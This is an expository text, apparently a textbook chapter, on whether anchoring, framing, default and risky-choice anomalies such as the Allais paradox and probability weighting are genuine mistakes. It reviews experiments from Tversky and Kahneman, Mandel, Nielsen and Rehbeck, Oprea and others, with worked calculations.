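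If the buyer has no price for the chocolates until someone asks, neither $25 nor $16 departs from what she wants, so neither is a mistake. But neither is good evidence of a preference. If she pays $22 after the high number, we can't conclude that she is better off than if she had kept her money. Ariely and colleagues also conclude that people's choices may not make them as well off as possible, even when the choices are fully informed and affect nobody else. They add that shops run a version of the experiment whenever they price a new product. Prices are supposed to reflect what people want, but posted prices that act as anchors also influence it.

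### Holding a range of prices

The buyer may have no exact price in mind but still have a preference in the form of a range of acceptable prices, as the MBA students seem to have had. If her range runs from $16 to $25, an anchor can move her offer within it without causing a mistake, but an offer of $40 would be a mistake.

The poetry experiments also fit this account. Being asked about paying made about a third of the Berkeley students willing to come for free, but hardly any of them would pay $2, so the question had a limited effect on their answers. If someone's range runs from slightly bad to slightly good, the first question may determine whether a longer reading seems better or worse. Ariely and colleagues chose poetry because it was ambiguous in this way, and they accept that some experiences are clearly good or clearly bad. They suspect that jobs, marriages and holidays are more open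 to arbitrary influence than a poetry reading, because such experiences mix so many good and bad things.

A buyer who finds any price within a range equally acceptable can be hard to tell apart from one who stops adjusting too soon, because both offer $25 after a high number and $16 after a low one. But the buyer who stops too soon has a price within that range that would suit her better than the rest, so further thought should bring her towards it from both ends. Practice did not bring prices closer together in the noise experiments, which is some evidence for ranges, although people may have just stuck to their first price.

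More than one of these explanations may apply to a single offer. The table shows what each implies about the buyer and what an experimenter could look for.

| Explanation | What the anchor changes | Verdict on the anchored price | Observation that would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping too soon | How far she moves towards her best price | Mistake about what the good is worth to her | Less time leaves answers closer to the anchor, and more thought brings them together |
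| Avoiding extremes | Which answers feel too far away | Mistake if it costs her money, though the habit may be sensible | A wider range of permitted answers leads to larger moves |
| Selective recall | Which facts about the good come to mind | Mistake about the good | Reminding her of the other facts removes the effect |
| Taking a hint | What she believes about quality or the usual price | Reasonable, and a mistake only if the hint misleads her | The effect disappears when she believes that the number is random |
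| Scale distortion | How she turns her liking into a number | No change in value, but a mistake if she pays on the stated price | Prices move, while choices that need no numbers stay the same |
| Costly thought | Where she starts, and so where she stops | Sensible use of effort, but still the wrong price | Higher stakes or easier thinking brings answers closer together |
| No prior price | The preference she constructs | No mistake, but weak evidence of what she wants | More information and thought don't bring answers together, and even good and bad can switch |
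| A range of prices | Which price she picks from the range | No mistake inside the range, a mistake outside it | Anchors move prices only between limits that stay fixed |

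## Framing: same options, different descriptions

An anchor adds a new number to a choice. Psychologists usually use the word "framing" for a change only in how the options are described. For example, people tend to rate the same ground beef as leaner when it is labelled "85% lean" than when it is labelled "15% fat".

*Invariance* is decision theorists' name for the principle that such changes should make no difference. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) defines it as the requirement that different representations of the same problem lead to the same preference. In the earlier notation, C(X, d) = C(X, d′) whenever d and d′ are descriptions of the same menu X. Tversky and Kahneman treat two descriptions as equivalent if the chooser would, on reflection, see them as versions of one problem. Most theories of choice assume invariance without stating it.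 The expected utility formula, for example, contains only utilities and probabilities, and has no term for how options are described.

Participants in a 1982 study said whether they preferred surgery or radiation for lung cancer. Some read that of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 live through the treatment, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years, while for radiation the figures are 100, 77 and 22. Others read the same statistics as deaths: 10, 32 and 66 for surgery, and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. Radiation was preferred by 18% of the first group and 44% of the second. Apparently, people see cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero as a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%. The wording affected experienced physicians as much as patients.

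### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) contains the most famous example of framing. They asked 152 students to imagine an outbreak that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes whose consequences scientists had estimated exactly. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 and a 2/3 probability of saving nobody. Most of the students (72%) chose A.

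Another 155 students chose between programme C, under which 400 people would die, and programme D, with a 1/3 probability that nobody would die and a 2/3 probability that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although C and D are A and B reworded. Each student saw only one version, but if nobody would gamble in the first version and take the sure option in the second, these figures imply that 22% would take the sure option either way, 28% would gamble either way, and the other half would switch with the description.

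The effect replicates well, although it is usually smaller than in the original study. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports an analysis of more than 40 studies with similar problems, in which 63% of people chose the sure option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss. It also reports the Many Labs project, which avoided publication bias by counting the results from every participating laboratory and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of about the same size. This corresponds to a gap of roughly 30 percentage points between the two groups if their percentages fall evenly on either side of 50%.

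### The argument for a mistake

The argument that these people are making a mistake has two premises: the two descriptions give the reader the same information, and the reader cares only about how many people live or die and with what probability. If so, anyone who would take the sure option under one description and gamble under the other must be choosing the worse programme at least once. Researchers can reach this conclusion without knowing which programme is better, but unless they know that, they can't say which of the two choices to correct.

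In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) point out that the argument needs a third premise, that one of the programmes is better by the chooser's own standards. Both programmes save 200 people on average, since 1/3 × 600 = 200. Someone who cares only about the average is indifferent between them, so neither choice is a mistake for that person.

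### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

The psychologist David Mandel challenged the first premise. In ordinary conversation a number often means a minimum, so someone who says they have £5 to lend may have more. If readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean 200 to 300, or 250 on average, the sure option beats the gamble, which saves 200 on average. If they take "400 people will die" to mean 400 to 500, or 450 on average, only 150 people survive and the gamble is better. Readers who switch between the two versions would then choose correctly both times.

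Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the sure option when it was described in terms of lives saved and 26% when it was described in terms of deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, but with only about 38 people per group, the reduction could easily have been due to chance. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the experiment in *Exactly* (2013) with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in his classes for years, with the same result.

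In another of Mandel's experiments, the effect appeared among people who read the number as a minimum but not among those who read it as exact. This supports his explanation, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Researchers can also remove the ambiguity by completing the description: "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved." Earlier experiments of this kind typically found that the framing effect disappeared, but they were small. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested 1,697 American adults on four problems about human lives, crops, an investment and wild animals. Complete descriptions reduced the framing effect from 24 percentage points to 10.

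| Source of the data | Wording | Chose the sure option, gain version | Chose the sure option, loss version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | Original | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| Mandel | Original | 58% | 26% | 32 |
| Mandel | With "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 |
| Simonsohn's classes | With "exactly" | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| DeKay | Usual, incomplete | 76.2% | 52.5% | 23.7 |
| DeKay | Complete | 75.0% | 65.1% | 9.9 |

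Incomplete descriptions therefore seem to account for more than half of the effect in DeKay's data. But that doesn't show that Mandel is right about the reason, because a complete description also puts the good and bad news side by side, which could also shrink the effect. The model that best explained the remaining gap assumed that people find "400 people will not be saved" less extreme than "no people will be saved". If so, they are reacting to how bad the words sound rather than assuming that more than 200 people will survive. McKenzie and colleagues add that similar effects occur in gambles for money, where people are unlikely to read a stated prize as a minimum.

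Even if people do read the number as a minimum, it isn't obvious that this makes their choices rational, a question Fisher (2020) raises in *Rationalising Framing Effects*. In the original problem, readers are told to assume that the estimates are exact. A reader who still takes 200 to be a minimum has misunderstood the options, which is a characterisation failure in Bernheim's sense. Mandel's explanation therefore still attributes a mistake to that reader, though a different kind.

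### Information in the wording

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie have a different objection to the first premise. "Half full" and "half empty" are logically equivalent, because each is true whenever the other is. But people are more likely to call a cup half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can learn something about the cup's history.

In one of their experiments, each participant had a full cup of water and an empty one. The experimenters asked them to pour half the water into the empty cup, and then to put one of the cups on the edge of the table. Some were asked for "a half-full cup" and others for "a half-empty cup". Both cups held the same amount, but people who heard "half-empty" were more likely to pick the one that had started full.

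Wording can also reveal the speaker's opinion. In an earlier study, people acting as managers gave a research team a larger budget after reading that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than after reading that 20 had failed. When Sher and McKenzie asked participants to describe such a team to a manager, they were more likely to mention successes if they knew the team was strong. The managers who gave more money to the "30 successes" team were therefore responding to a real clue about its quality.

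A calculation shows how much a patient could learn from such a clue. Suppose half of all new treatments are better than the old ones, and doctors quote the survival rate for 80% of the better treatments but only 40% of the worse ones. For the rest, they quote the death rate. Out of 100 treatments, patients will hear a survival rate for 40 better ones and 20 worse ones, and a death rate for 10 better ones and 30 worse ones. It would therefore be a mistake to ignore the wording, because a patient who hears "85% survive" should put the chance that the treatment is an improvement at two in three, and one who hears "15% die" should put it at one in four.

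McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment that tested whether such inferences are enough to produce a framing effect. One group rated a basketball player who either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots", and valued him more when the description mentioned shots made. A second group read the same descriptions and guessed how well a typical player shoots. They guessed lower when the description mentioned shots made, which would make this player look better by comparison. A third group read a complete description of the player (40% made, 60% missed) and a guess from someone in the second group. They too valued him more when the guess came from someone who had read about shots made, although nobody had framed the player's record for them.

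In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect with the player, but were as susceptible as everyone else to the wording of a medical problem. We would expect this if wording matters most to people who don't already know what is typical. The third group's result shows only that inference can produce the effect, however, and positive words may also work more directly, by bringing pleasant things to mind.

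In the laboratory, experimenters choose the wording at random, so it carries no information about the player or the treatment. Participants usually don't know this, so they can reasonably treat the wording as a clue. If they saw a coin toss decide between "85% survive" and "15% die" and still responded differently to the two descriptions, they could no longer justify the difference that way.

This objection doesn't yet explain the disease problem. One version describes both the sure option and the gamble in terms of lives saved, and the other describes both in terms of deaths, so someone would have to show why talking about lives saved hints that the sure option is better than the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established this. The lung cancer problem is similar, because it gives full statistics for both treatments in the same terms.

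### Competing reasons

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez questions whether people need to value an option the same way under every description, even when they know the descriptions are equivalent. He discusses a Greek tragedy in which Agamemnon must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon can think of the act as obeying the goddess Artemis or as murdering his child. Both descriptions are true, and each gives him a reason that matters. Bermúdez thinks a rational person facing such a conflict should be able to look at the choice both ways.

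Something similar could happen in the disease problem. Reading "200 people will be saved" may make someone want to guarantee that some people survive, while reading "400 people will die" may make her want to give everyone a chance. If she cares about both aims and has no settled way of weighing them, her ranking of the programmes is incomplete. Neither programme is better by her own standards, so she makes no mistake by choosing A under one description and D under the other.

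Being torn between two aims is different from being indifferent, and an experimenter could tell the two apart by improving one option slightly. If programme A saved 201 people instead of 200, someone who had been exactly indifferent should now choose it whatever the wording. Someone torn between two aims might still switch when the wording changes, because one more life doesn't settle which aim matters more.

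Bermúdez doesn't use competing reasons to explain simple problems like this one, and that explanation suits Agamemnon's case much better. "Obeying Artemis" and "murdering Iphigenia" mention different features of the same act. Kühberger thinks it is harder to defend valuing a project differently depending on whether its chances are described as 70% success or 30% failure. The wording may also make people overlook a reason they would have found decisive. If a reader forgets that programme A guarantees 200 survivors, and would have chosen it had she remembered, she has made a mistake, however many legitimate aims she has.

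### Staying with the default

Defaults raise the same problem outside the laboratory. At the American firm that Goldin and Reck studied, far more new employees joined the pension plan when they had to opt out than when they had to sign up. The plan was the same, but employees who did nothing were enrolled in the first case and not in the second.

Suppose Ann's employer sets her pension contribution at 3% of her pay, and she leaves it there. Her payslip would look the same whatever the explanation. She may not have noticed that she could change the contribution. She may have noticed but found the form too much trouble, or assumed that her employer picked 3% because it suits people like her. Or she may want to contribute 3%.

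The employer now considers making everyone fill in the form. If Ann would be $400 better off contributing 6% but hadn't noticed the option, staying at 3% was a mistake, and a form that might cost her $20 of effort would leave her $380 better off. But if the time and worry of deciding cost her $500, she was right to keep the default, and making her choose would leave her $100 worse off. If 3% already suits her best, the form wastes $20 of effort. An economist who assumes that only effort keeps her from gaining the $400 must conclude that a short form costs her at least that much, which is a good reason to suspect that something besides effort keeps her at 3%.

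If Ann takes the default as advice, her choice depends on what she believes about her employer. She may be right to follow it if the employer knows more about pensions than she does. If the employer chose 3% to save money on matching contributions, she has drawn a reasonable but false conclusion, and telling her the reason might be enough to change her mind. Defaults often reflect an opinion. In experiments, people who favoured organ donation were more likely to make it the default for others. Default effects also persist when opting out takes very little effort, so effort probably doesn't fully explain them.

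Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, compared how defaults affect workers' welfare if workers stay with them because of the cost of opting out, procrastination, inattention or anchoring. The best default, the size of the welfare effects and the amount of ambiguity that remained all depended on the explanation and on which of a worker's choices the analyst treated as evidence of what the worker wants.

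Anchoring shows where the ambiguity comes from. Suppose a 3% default makes Ann think 4% is the right contribution, while a 10% default makes her think 7% is. Moving her from 4% to 7% helps her according to her judgement under the higher default, but hurts her according to her judgement under the lower one. As with the chocolate bar at £2, her choices alone don't show whether the change is an improvement. Inattention doesn't create this difficulty, because the default affects whether she chooses but not what she thinks best.

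### Which framing effects are mistakes

The clearest mistake comes from another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected amount to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. Only 3% chose that pair. When the experimenters showed the combined amounts to a different group of 86 people, all of them chose the better option.

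People can prefer the extra $10 without having a complete ranking of gambles, and no plausible hint in the wording could justify giving it up. McKenzie and colleagues accept that this pattern violates a sound principle, but they doubt that such carefully matched pairs of choices are common outside the laboratory. Tversky and Kahneman found similar behaviour in a version with real payoffs.

Tversky and Kahneman relied on their impression that people want to be consistent once they see both versions of the disease problem, but the evidence is less clear. In Deborah Frisch's two 1993 experiments, 69% and 47% of the people who had switched agreed afterwards that they should have treated the versions alike. In a more recent experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, people who had switched rated responding differently as somewhat reasonable (1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3), and arguments for and against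 invariance barely changed their minds. That experiment counted only the 53% of participants who passed a difficult comprehension question, and the paper cites another study that got rather different results on whether people endorse such principles.

People who switch and then say the wording shouldn't have mattered have good reason to regard one of their choices as a mistake, unless they were indifferent between the options. This is probably true of many people who switch in the disease problem, but not all of them. The case for a mistake is stronger for the physicians in the lung cancer study, because they had full statistics for both treatments and presumably understood that 90% survival means 10% mortality. The evidence doesn't show that people are mistaken to value a team, a player or a treatment more highly because someone chose to describe it in positive terms, unless they know the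 choice of words was arbitrary. It also doesn't show that everyone who stays with a default is inattentive. An employer who wants to know whether Ann made a mistake has to find out whether she noticed the option, what she thought the default meant and how much trouble it would have been to change it.

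## Risky choice: Allais, probability weighting and loss aversion

The two versions of the disease problem describe the same programmes in different words. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices whose options differ, but under expected utility theory a person's answer to one still determines their answer to the other. Many people give a combination of answers that the theory rules out, and theorists have argued since then about whether those people are making a mistake.

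### The Allais problem

Suppose someone chooses between £1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same person then chooses between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million, each paying nothing otherwise. Mongin (2018) reports in *The Allais Paradox* that Allais claimed very prudent people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of £5 million in the second.

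Expected utility rules out that pair of answers whatever the prizes are worth to the person. Write u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of £5 million, £1 million and nothing. The two answers then imply:

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0), so **0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)**

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0), so **0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1)**

These contradict each other. Risk aversion doesn't resolve the contradiction, because u already reflects how much less a person may value the fifth million than the first.

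Theorists usually blame a condition called *independence*. If a person prefers gamble p to gamble q, they should also prefer a coin toss between p and a third gamble r to a coin toss between q and r, and likewise for any other odds of getting r. In each of Allais's choices, both options include the same 89% chance of r, which is £1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under independence, r shouldn't affect either answer. Mongin points out that the argument also assumes that people treat a two-stage gamble as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall probabilities. For example, an 11% chance of playing a gamble that pays £5 million ten times in eleven has to count as a 10% chance of £5 million.

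### Savage changes his mind

At a conference in Paris, Allais put such a problem to Leonard Savage, a statistician who was then developing his own version of expected utility. Savage gave the pair of answers that expected utility rules out. He later worked through the problem by imagining a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1m for certain | £1m | £1m | £1m |
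| Gamble instead of the certain £1m | Nothing | £5m | £1m |
| 11% chance of £1m | £1m | £1m | Nothing |
| 10% chance of £5m | Nothing | £5m | Nothing |

If the draw produces any ticket from 12 to 100, the option chosen makes no difference to the prize. If it produces one of the first eleven, both choices are between £1 million and ten chances in eleven of £5 million. Savage decided he should choose the same way both times. He kept the certain prize and switched to the 11% chance of £1 million in the other choice, writing that "I have corrected an error".

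Savage's reasoning is hard to fault if tickets 12 to 100 are irrelevant, but Allais denied that they are. In the first choice, those tickets complete the guarantee of a million, and a prudent person may value a guarantee at more than the sum of its parts. The second choice offers no guarantee to protect, since the person will probably get nothing either way. Mongin shows that Allais meant this as a claim about what a "rational man" may do. Economists later treated Allais's problem mainly as evidence that expected utility describes people badly, which Savage could have accepted without giving up his view of how people should choose.

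One defence of the common answers is that "nothing" isn't the same outcome in both choices. Someone who turns down a certain million and draws ticket 1 will know what they gave up. Suppose £5 million has a utility of 120, £1 million 100 and nothing 0. The gamble is then worth 12 + 89 = 101, against 100 for the certain million, and in the second choice the 10% chance of £5 million is worth 12 against 11. If the regret of drawing ticket 1 lowers utility by a further r, the gamble in the first choice is worth only 101 − 0.01r. The certain million is better if r is more than 100, so the regret has to outweigh the utility of winning a million. But if £5 million has a utility of only 112, the gamble is worth 100.2 before regret, and any r above 20 is enough. This defence redescribes the outcome, just as Erna's apple was redescribed as "the last apple", and it is plausible for people who would feel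 that regret. It doesn't help someone who wouldn't, and who only finds certainty attractive when it appears in a question.

### Arguing with people who break the rule

Savage changed one of his answers because an argument persuaded him. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) tested whether the same kind of argument would persuade other people. They gave 29 people an Allais problem, showed them an argument against the answers they had given, and asked them to choose again. Few of those who had broken Savage's principle changed their answers to obey it. The sample was small, though, and the payoffs were hypothetical.

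Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and real payoffs. People who had broken the principle read Savage's case for obeying it, and people who had obeyed it read Allais's case for breaking it. The share who broke it was about 41% both before and after, but many people switched. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 now obeyed it, and of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 now broke it. Before the arguments, violations in the direction Allais described were about as common as violations in the opposite direction. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 people who broke the principle did so in Allais's direction.

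More than a third of the people who already obeyed the principle abandoned it after hearing an argument against it. They should have been harder to persuade if Savage's argument merely exposed an error. Some may have been deferring to the experimenter, or have been nearly indifferent between the gambles. Either way, a change of mind after hearing only one side is poor evidence about which answer was the mistake.

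### Letting people choose their own rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to remove the experimenter's authority from the test by showing people where their own choices conflicted. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first saw abstract rules of choice, drawn with coloured circles that stood for unspecified gambles. For each rule, they could have it applied automatically or make the relevant choice themselves. Someone who picked transitivity, for instance, and then chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. The participants next made 33 choices between gambles, many taken from earlier studies because people tend to break the rules when making them. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had picked and the gambles they had chosen. They could change their choices of gamble, drop the rule, do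 both or leave everything as it was.

Six of the rules were standard principles, and two of these, independence and branch independence, bear on Allais. Branch independence says that replacing a result the two gambles share with another shared result shouldn't change the choice between them. The Allais problem makes this kind of replacement for tickets 12 to 100. The researchers also included the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A", to catch people who would agree to anything.

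| Rule | Picked the rule | Conflicts | Changed the gambles | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Choice doesn't change when a rejected option is removed | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Same two gambles, same choice | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Better chances of better prizes win (dominance) | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
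| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| All six | about 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The six opposite rules | 11% | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases people did both, or changed their gambles and still broke the rule.

People who wanted to follow a rule were no better at following it. Of those who picked independence, 75% later violated it at least once. When people resolved a conflict, they usually kept the rule and changed their gambles, and Nielsen and Rehbeck count those changes as corrected mistakes. Their 2019 working paper concluded that most violations in the sample were mistakes. The published article doesn't claim this, because the table shows that people changed their gambles in just under half of all conflicts, and in only a third of those over independence. The share was higher for branch independence,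 but that figure comes from only 22 conflicts.

### Error or pressure to be consistent?

People who have just said they want to follow a rule may change their gambles to fit it to avoid looking foolish, even if they were happy with the gambles. The opposite rules help check for this, because hardly anyone has a good reason to follow them. In the laboratory, people who had picked an opposite rule were more likely to drop it than to change their gambles. So the content of the rule mattered, at least when all six rules are taken together.

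The check is much less reassuring for independence alone. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter version online with 500 college-educated Americans. When people broke independence after picking it, they changed their gambles 31% of the time and dropped the rule 24% of the time. When they broke the opposite rule after picking it, they did so 31% and 22% of the time. People were as willing to revise their gambles to fit a senseless rule as to fit the one that expected utility requires. Mixtures of gambles are hard to follow, so some people may not have understood either rule. If so, their revisions to fit independence are weak evidence that they endorsed it.

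The online participants also answered puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Among those who did worse than average, 36% changed their gambles to fit the independence rule and 17% dropped the rule, compared with 27% and 30% among those who did better. If careful thought led people to obey independence, one would expect those who did better to change their gambles more often and drop the rule less often. The people who changed their gambles responded faster than those who dropped the rule (28 seconds compared with 41). They may have been surer of what they wanted, or may have been using the rule to settle choices they found difficult. One participant, who switched all the gambles that conflicted with the rule, said they had been the most troubling to choose between.

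Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the Ohio design made the standard rules look better than they are, because it presented them next to absurd opposites and showed nothing to suggest why a person might want to break them. They removed the opposite rules, called the remaining ones "choice assistants", and displayed the gambles so that people could see what each would pay in the same circumstances. Participants then reviewed together all the choices a rule applied to, including those that were consistent with it.

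One of their problems shows what the display can bring out:

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but A has a 42% chance of €9 and B only 38%, so A is better by 0.04 × 9 = 36 cents on average. In the last column, however, A pays nothing and B pays €30. A person who badly wants to avoid that outcome might sensibly give up the 36 cents by choosing B.

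With these changes, only 40% of the 237 participants at the University of Bonn picked branch independence, compared with 82% in Ohio. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and obeying it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the violations they could classify this way, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. For dominance, intentional violations and mistakes were about equally common.

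"Intentional" may be too strong for some of them. Participants who declined a rule chose for themselves, so someone who agreed with the rule but liked making their own decisions would also decline it. Someone who didn't understand the rule would also appear to have rejected it. Still, the two experiments together make it hard to argue that Allais's answers are generally mistakes. Participants in Ohio treated intransitive choices as mistakes once they noticed them. Many people don't treat violations of independence that way, and how many depends on what the experimenter shows them.

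### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's *prospect theory*, published in 1979 and revised in 1992, was meant to describe how people choose between gambles, whether or not they choose well. It departs from expected utility in three ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, rather than by their total wealth. They multiply the value of each outcome by a *decision weight*, which is larger than the outcome's probability when that probability is small and smaller when it is large. Losses also matter more to them than gains of the same size, which is called *loss aversion*.

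The weights can produce Allais's answers, and *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* (2007) describes them as the most common explanation. Take the earlier values of 120 for £5 million, 100 for £1 million and 0 for nothing, and suppose that probabilities of 10%, 11% and 89% get weights of 0.19, 0.20 and 0.70. Certainty has a weight of 1. The options are then worth:

- the certain million: 1 × 100 = 100
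- the gamble in its place: 0.19 × 120 + 0.70 × 100 = 92.8
- the 11% chance of £1 million: 0.20 × 100 = 20
- the 10% chance of £5 million: 0.19 × 120 = 22.8

The person takes the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of £5 million in the second. In the first choice, the gamble gives a 99% chance of winning something, but the weights on its prizes add up to only 0.89, so the 1% chance of nothing makes the gamble much less attractive. In the second choice, 10% and 11% get nearly the same weight, so the person chooses the bigger prize.

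Loss aversion works in a similar way. Suppose someone weighs losses twice as heavily as gains and is offered a coin toss that wins $16 or loses $10. The toss pays $3 on average, but if we leave the probabilities unweighted for simplicity, its value to this person is 0.5 × 16 − 2 × 0.5 × 10 = −2, so they turn it down.

The theory describes behaviour better than expected utility does. Li (2020), in *Essays in Bounded Rationality and Economic Experiments*, found in a laboratory test that the later version of prospect theory outperformed expected utility, as did a rival theory in which unusual outcomes attract more attention. The two alternatives performed similarly. But a weight of 0.19 on a 10% chance could mean several things. The person may think the chance is really 19%, a false belief that could be corrected. They may know it is 10% and care especially about unlikely prizes, which would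 be a preference. Or they may be unable to work out what the gamble is worth and be guessing.

### The same pattern without the risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, looked for evidence of guessing by removing the risk. He described each gamble as 100 boxes of money. In one example, 90 boxes hold $25 and 10 are empty. In the gamble, the experimenter opens one box at random and pays what is inside, which gives a 90% chance of $25. In what Oprea calls the gamble's *mirror*, the experimenter pays a hundredth of the boxes' total, which is $22.50 for certain. The boxes and the arithmetic needed to value them are the same in both versions, but the mirror has no risk, so valuing it at $19 is a mistake and can't reflect a risk preference.

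The gambles normally produce the *fourfold pattern*, which economists regard as the characteristic sign of probability weighting. People value a 10% chance of $25 at more than the $2.50 it pays on average, and a 90% chance at less than $22.50. Their attitude to risk reverses for losses. They would pay more than $2.50 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $25, but less than $22.50 to avoid a 90% chance.

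Oprea's main experiment had 184 online participants, who each valued both gambles and mirrors. The fourfold pattern and apparent loss aversion both appeared about as strongly in the mirrors as in the gambles. If 50 boxes hold $16 and 50 hold −$10, for example, the mirror pays $3 for certain, but people turned down sure gains of this kind as if they might lose $10. Participants who misvalued the mirrors most also tended to show the fourfold pattern most strongly in the gambles. The results held up with different ways of asking, easier numbers, and better-trained university students playing for higher stakes. Oprea concludes that probability weighting and loss aversion in such experiments are largely mistakes people make because the options are hard to value, and that policymakers should not treat them as tastes.

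In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (2025), Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalysed the data and attributed the result to a confusing experiment. Three-quarters of the participants had made errors on questions testing whether they understood the instructions, and these participants' choices made mirrors and gambles look equivalent. They also chose plainly worse options five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies.

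Confusion could produce Oprea's result in two ways. Participants who mistook the mirrors for gambles would value them as gambles, so any real risk preferences would carry over. Participants who answered at random would create a false pattern in the averages. Suppose a fifth of people tick a random price between $0 and $25, averaging $12.50, and the rest value the mirrors correctly. The average for the $22.50 mirror falls to 0.8 × 22.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $20.50, and the average for the $2.50 mirror rises to $4.50. This looks like probability weighting, although no one in the example is weighting probabilities. Random errors usually cancel out in an average, but they can't when the correct answer is close to one end of the scale.

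Oprea replied that the link between each person's errors in the mirrors and their pattern in the gambles remains about as strong among people who made no errors in training. This is a good answer to the charge that confusion explains all the results. The link shows that something affects both tasks, but not how much of the pattern in the gambles it explains. The two could be perfectly correlated even if people who undervalue the mirror by 20 cents undervalue the gamble by $4. Mistakes in the mirrors also show only that people can produce this pattern without caring about risk, and someone could still produce it in gambles because they do care. Complexity probably accounts for part of what economists have been calling risk preference, but the disputed data don't show whether it accounts for most of it.

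### Guessing from the middle

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber approached the same question by asking people how sure they were of their answers. They call doubt about which choice is best for oneself *cognitive uncertainty*. People with more of it respond less to differences in probability, so their valuations bunch towards the middle. Making a problem more complicated has the same effect. Someone with a settled taste for long shots should be able to state it with confidence, so if the people with the strongest probability weighting are the ones who doubt their answers, much of that weighting is probably not a taste.

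Jaspersen and Ragin (2022), in *A Model of Anchoring and Adjustment for Decision-Making under Risk*, get a similar pattern from anchoring, with no outside number. Their example is a 70% chance of $50 and a 30% chance of $10, which is worth 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = $38 to someone indifferent to risk. Few people do that sum in their heads. In the model, a person starts from the plain average of the two prizes, $30, notices that the larger one is more likely, and moves up, but only to $35. In general:

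V = A + γ(EU − A)

Here A is the average utility of the possible outcomes, treated as equally likely, EU is the gamble's expected utility, and γ is the fraction of the distance from A to EU that the person covers, which is 5/8 in the example. Jaspersen and Ragin show that this is the same as using expected utility with each probability p replaced by γp + (1 − γ)/n, where n is the number of outcomes. The 70% chance gets a weight of 0.625 and the 30% chance a weight of 0.375, which again gives $35. An economist who saw only the price would infer probability weights that the person never used.

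The model also produces Allais's answers. Suppose £5 million, £1 million and nothing have utilities of 120, 100 and 0. The gamble in the first choice then has an anchor of 73.3 and a correct value of 101. A person who adjusts five-eighths of the way from the anchor to the correct value reaches 90.6, so they prefer the certain £1 million, which is worth 100. In the second choice, they value the 11% chance of £1 million at 25.6 and the 10% chance of £5 million at 30, so they choose the £5 million gamble.

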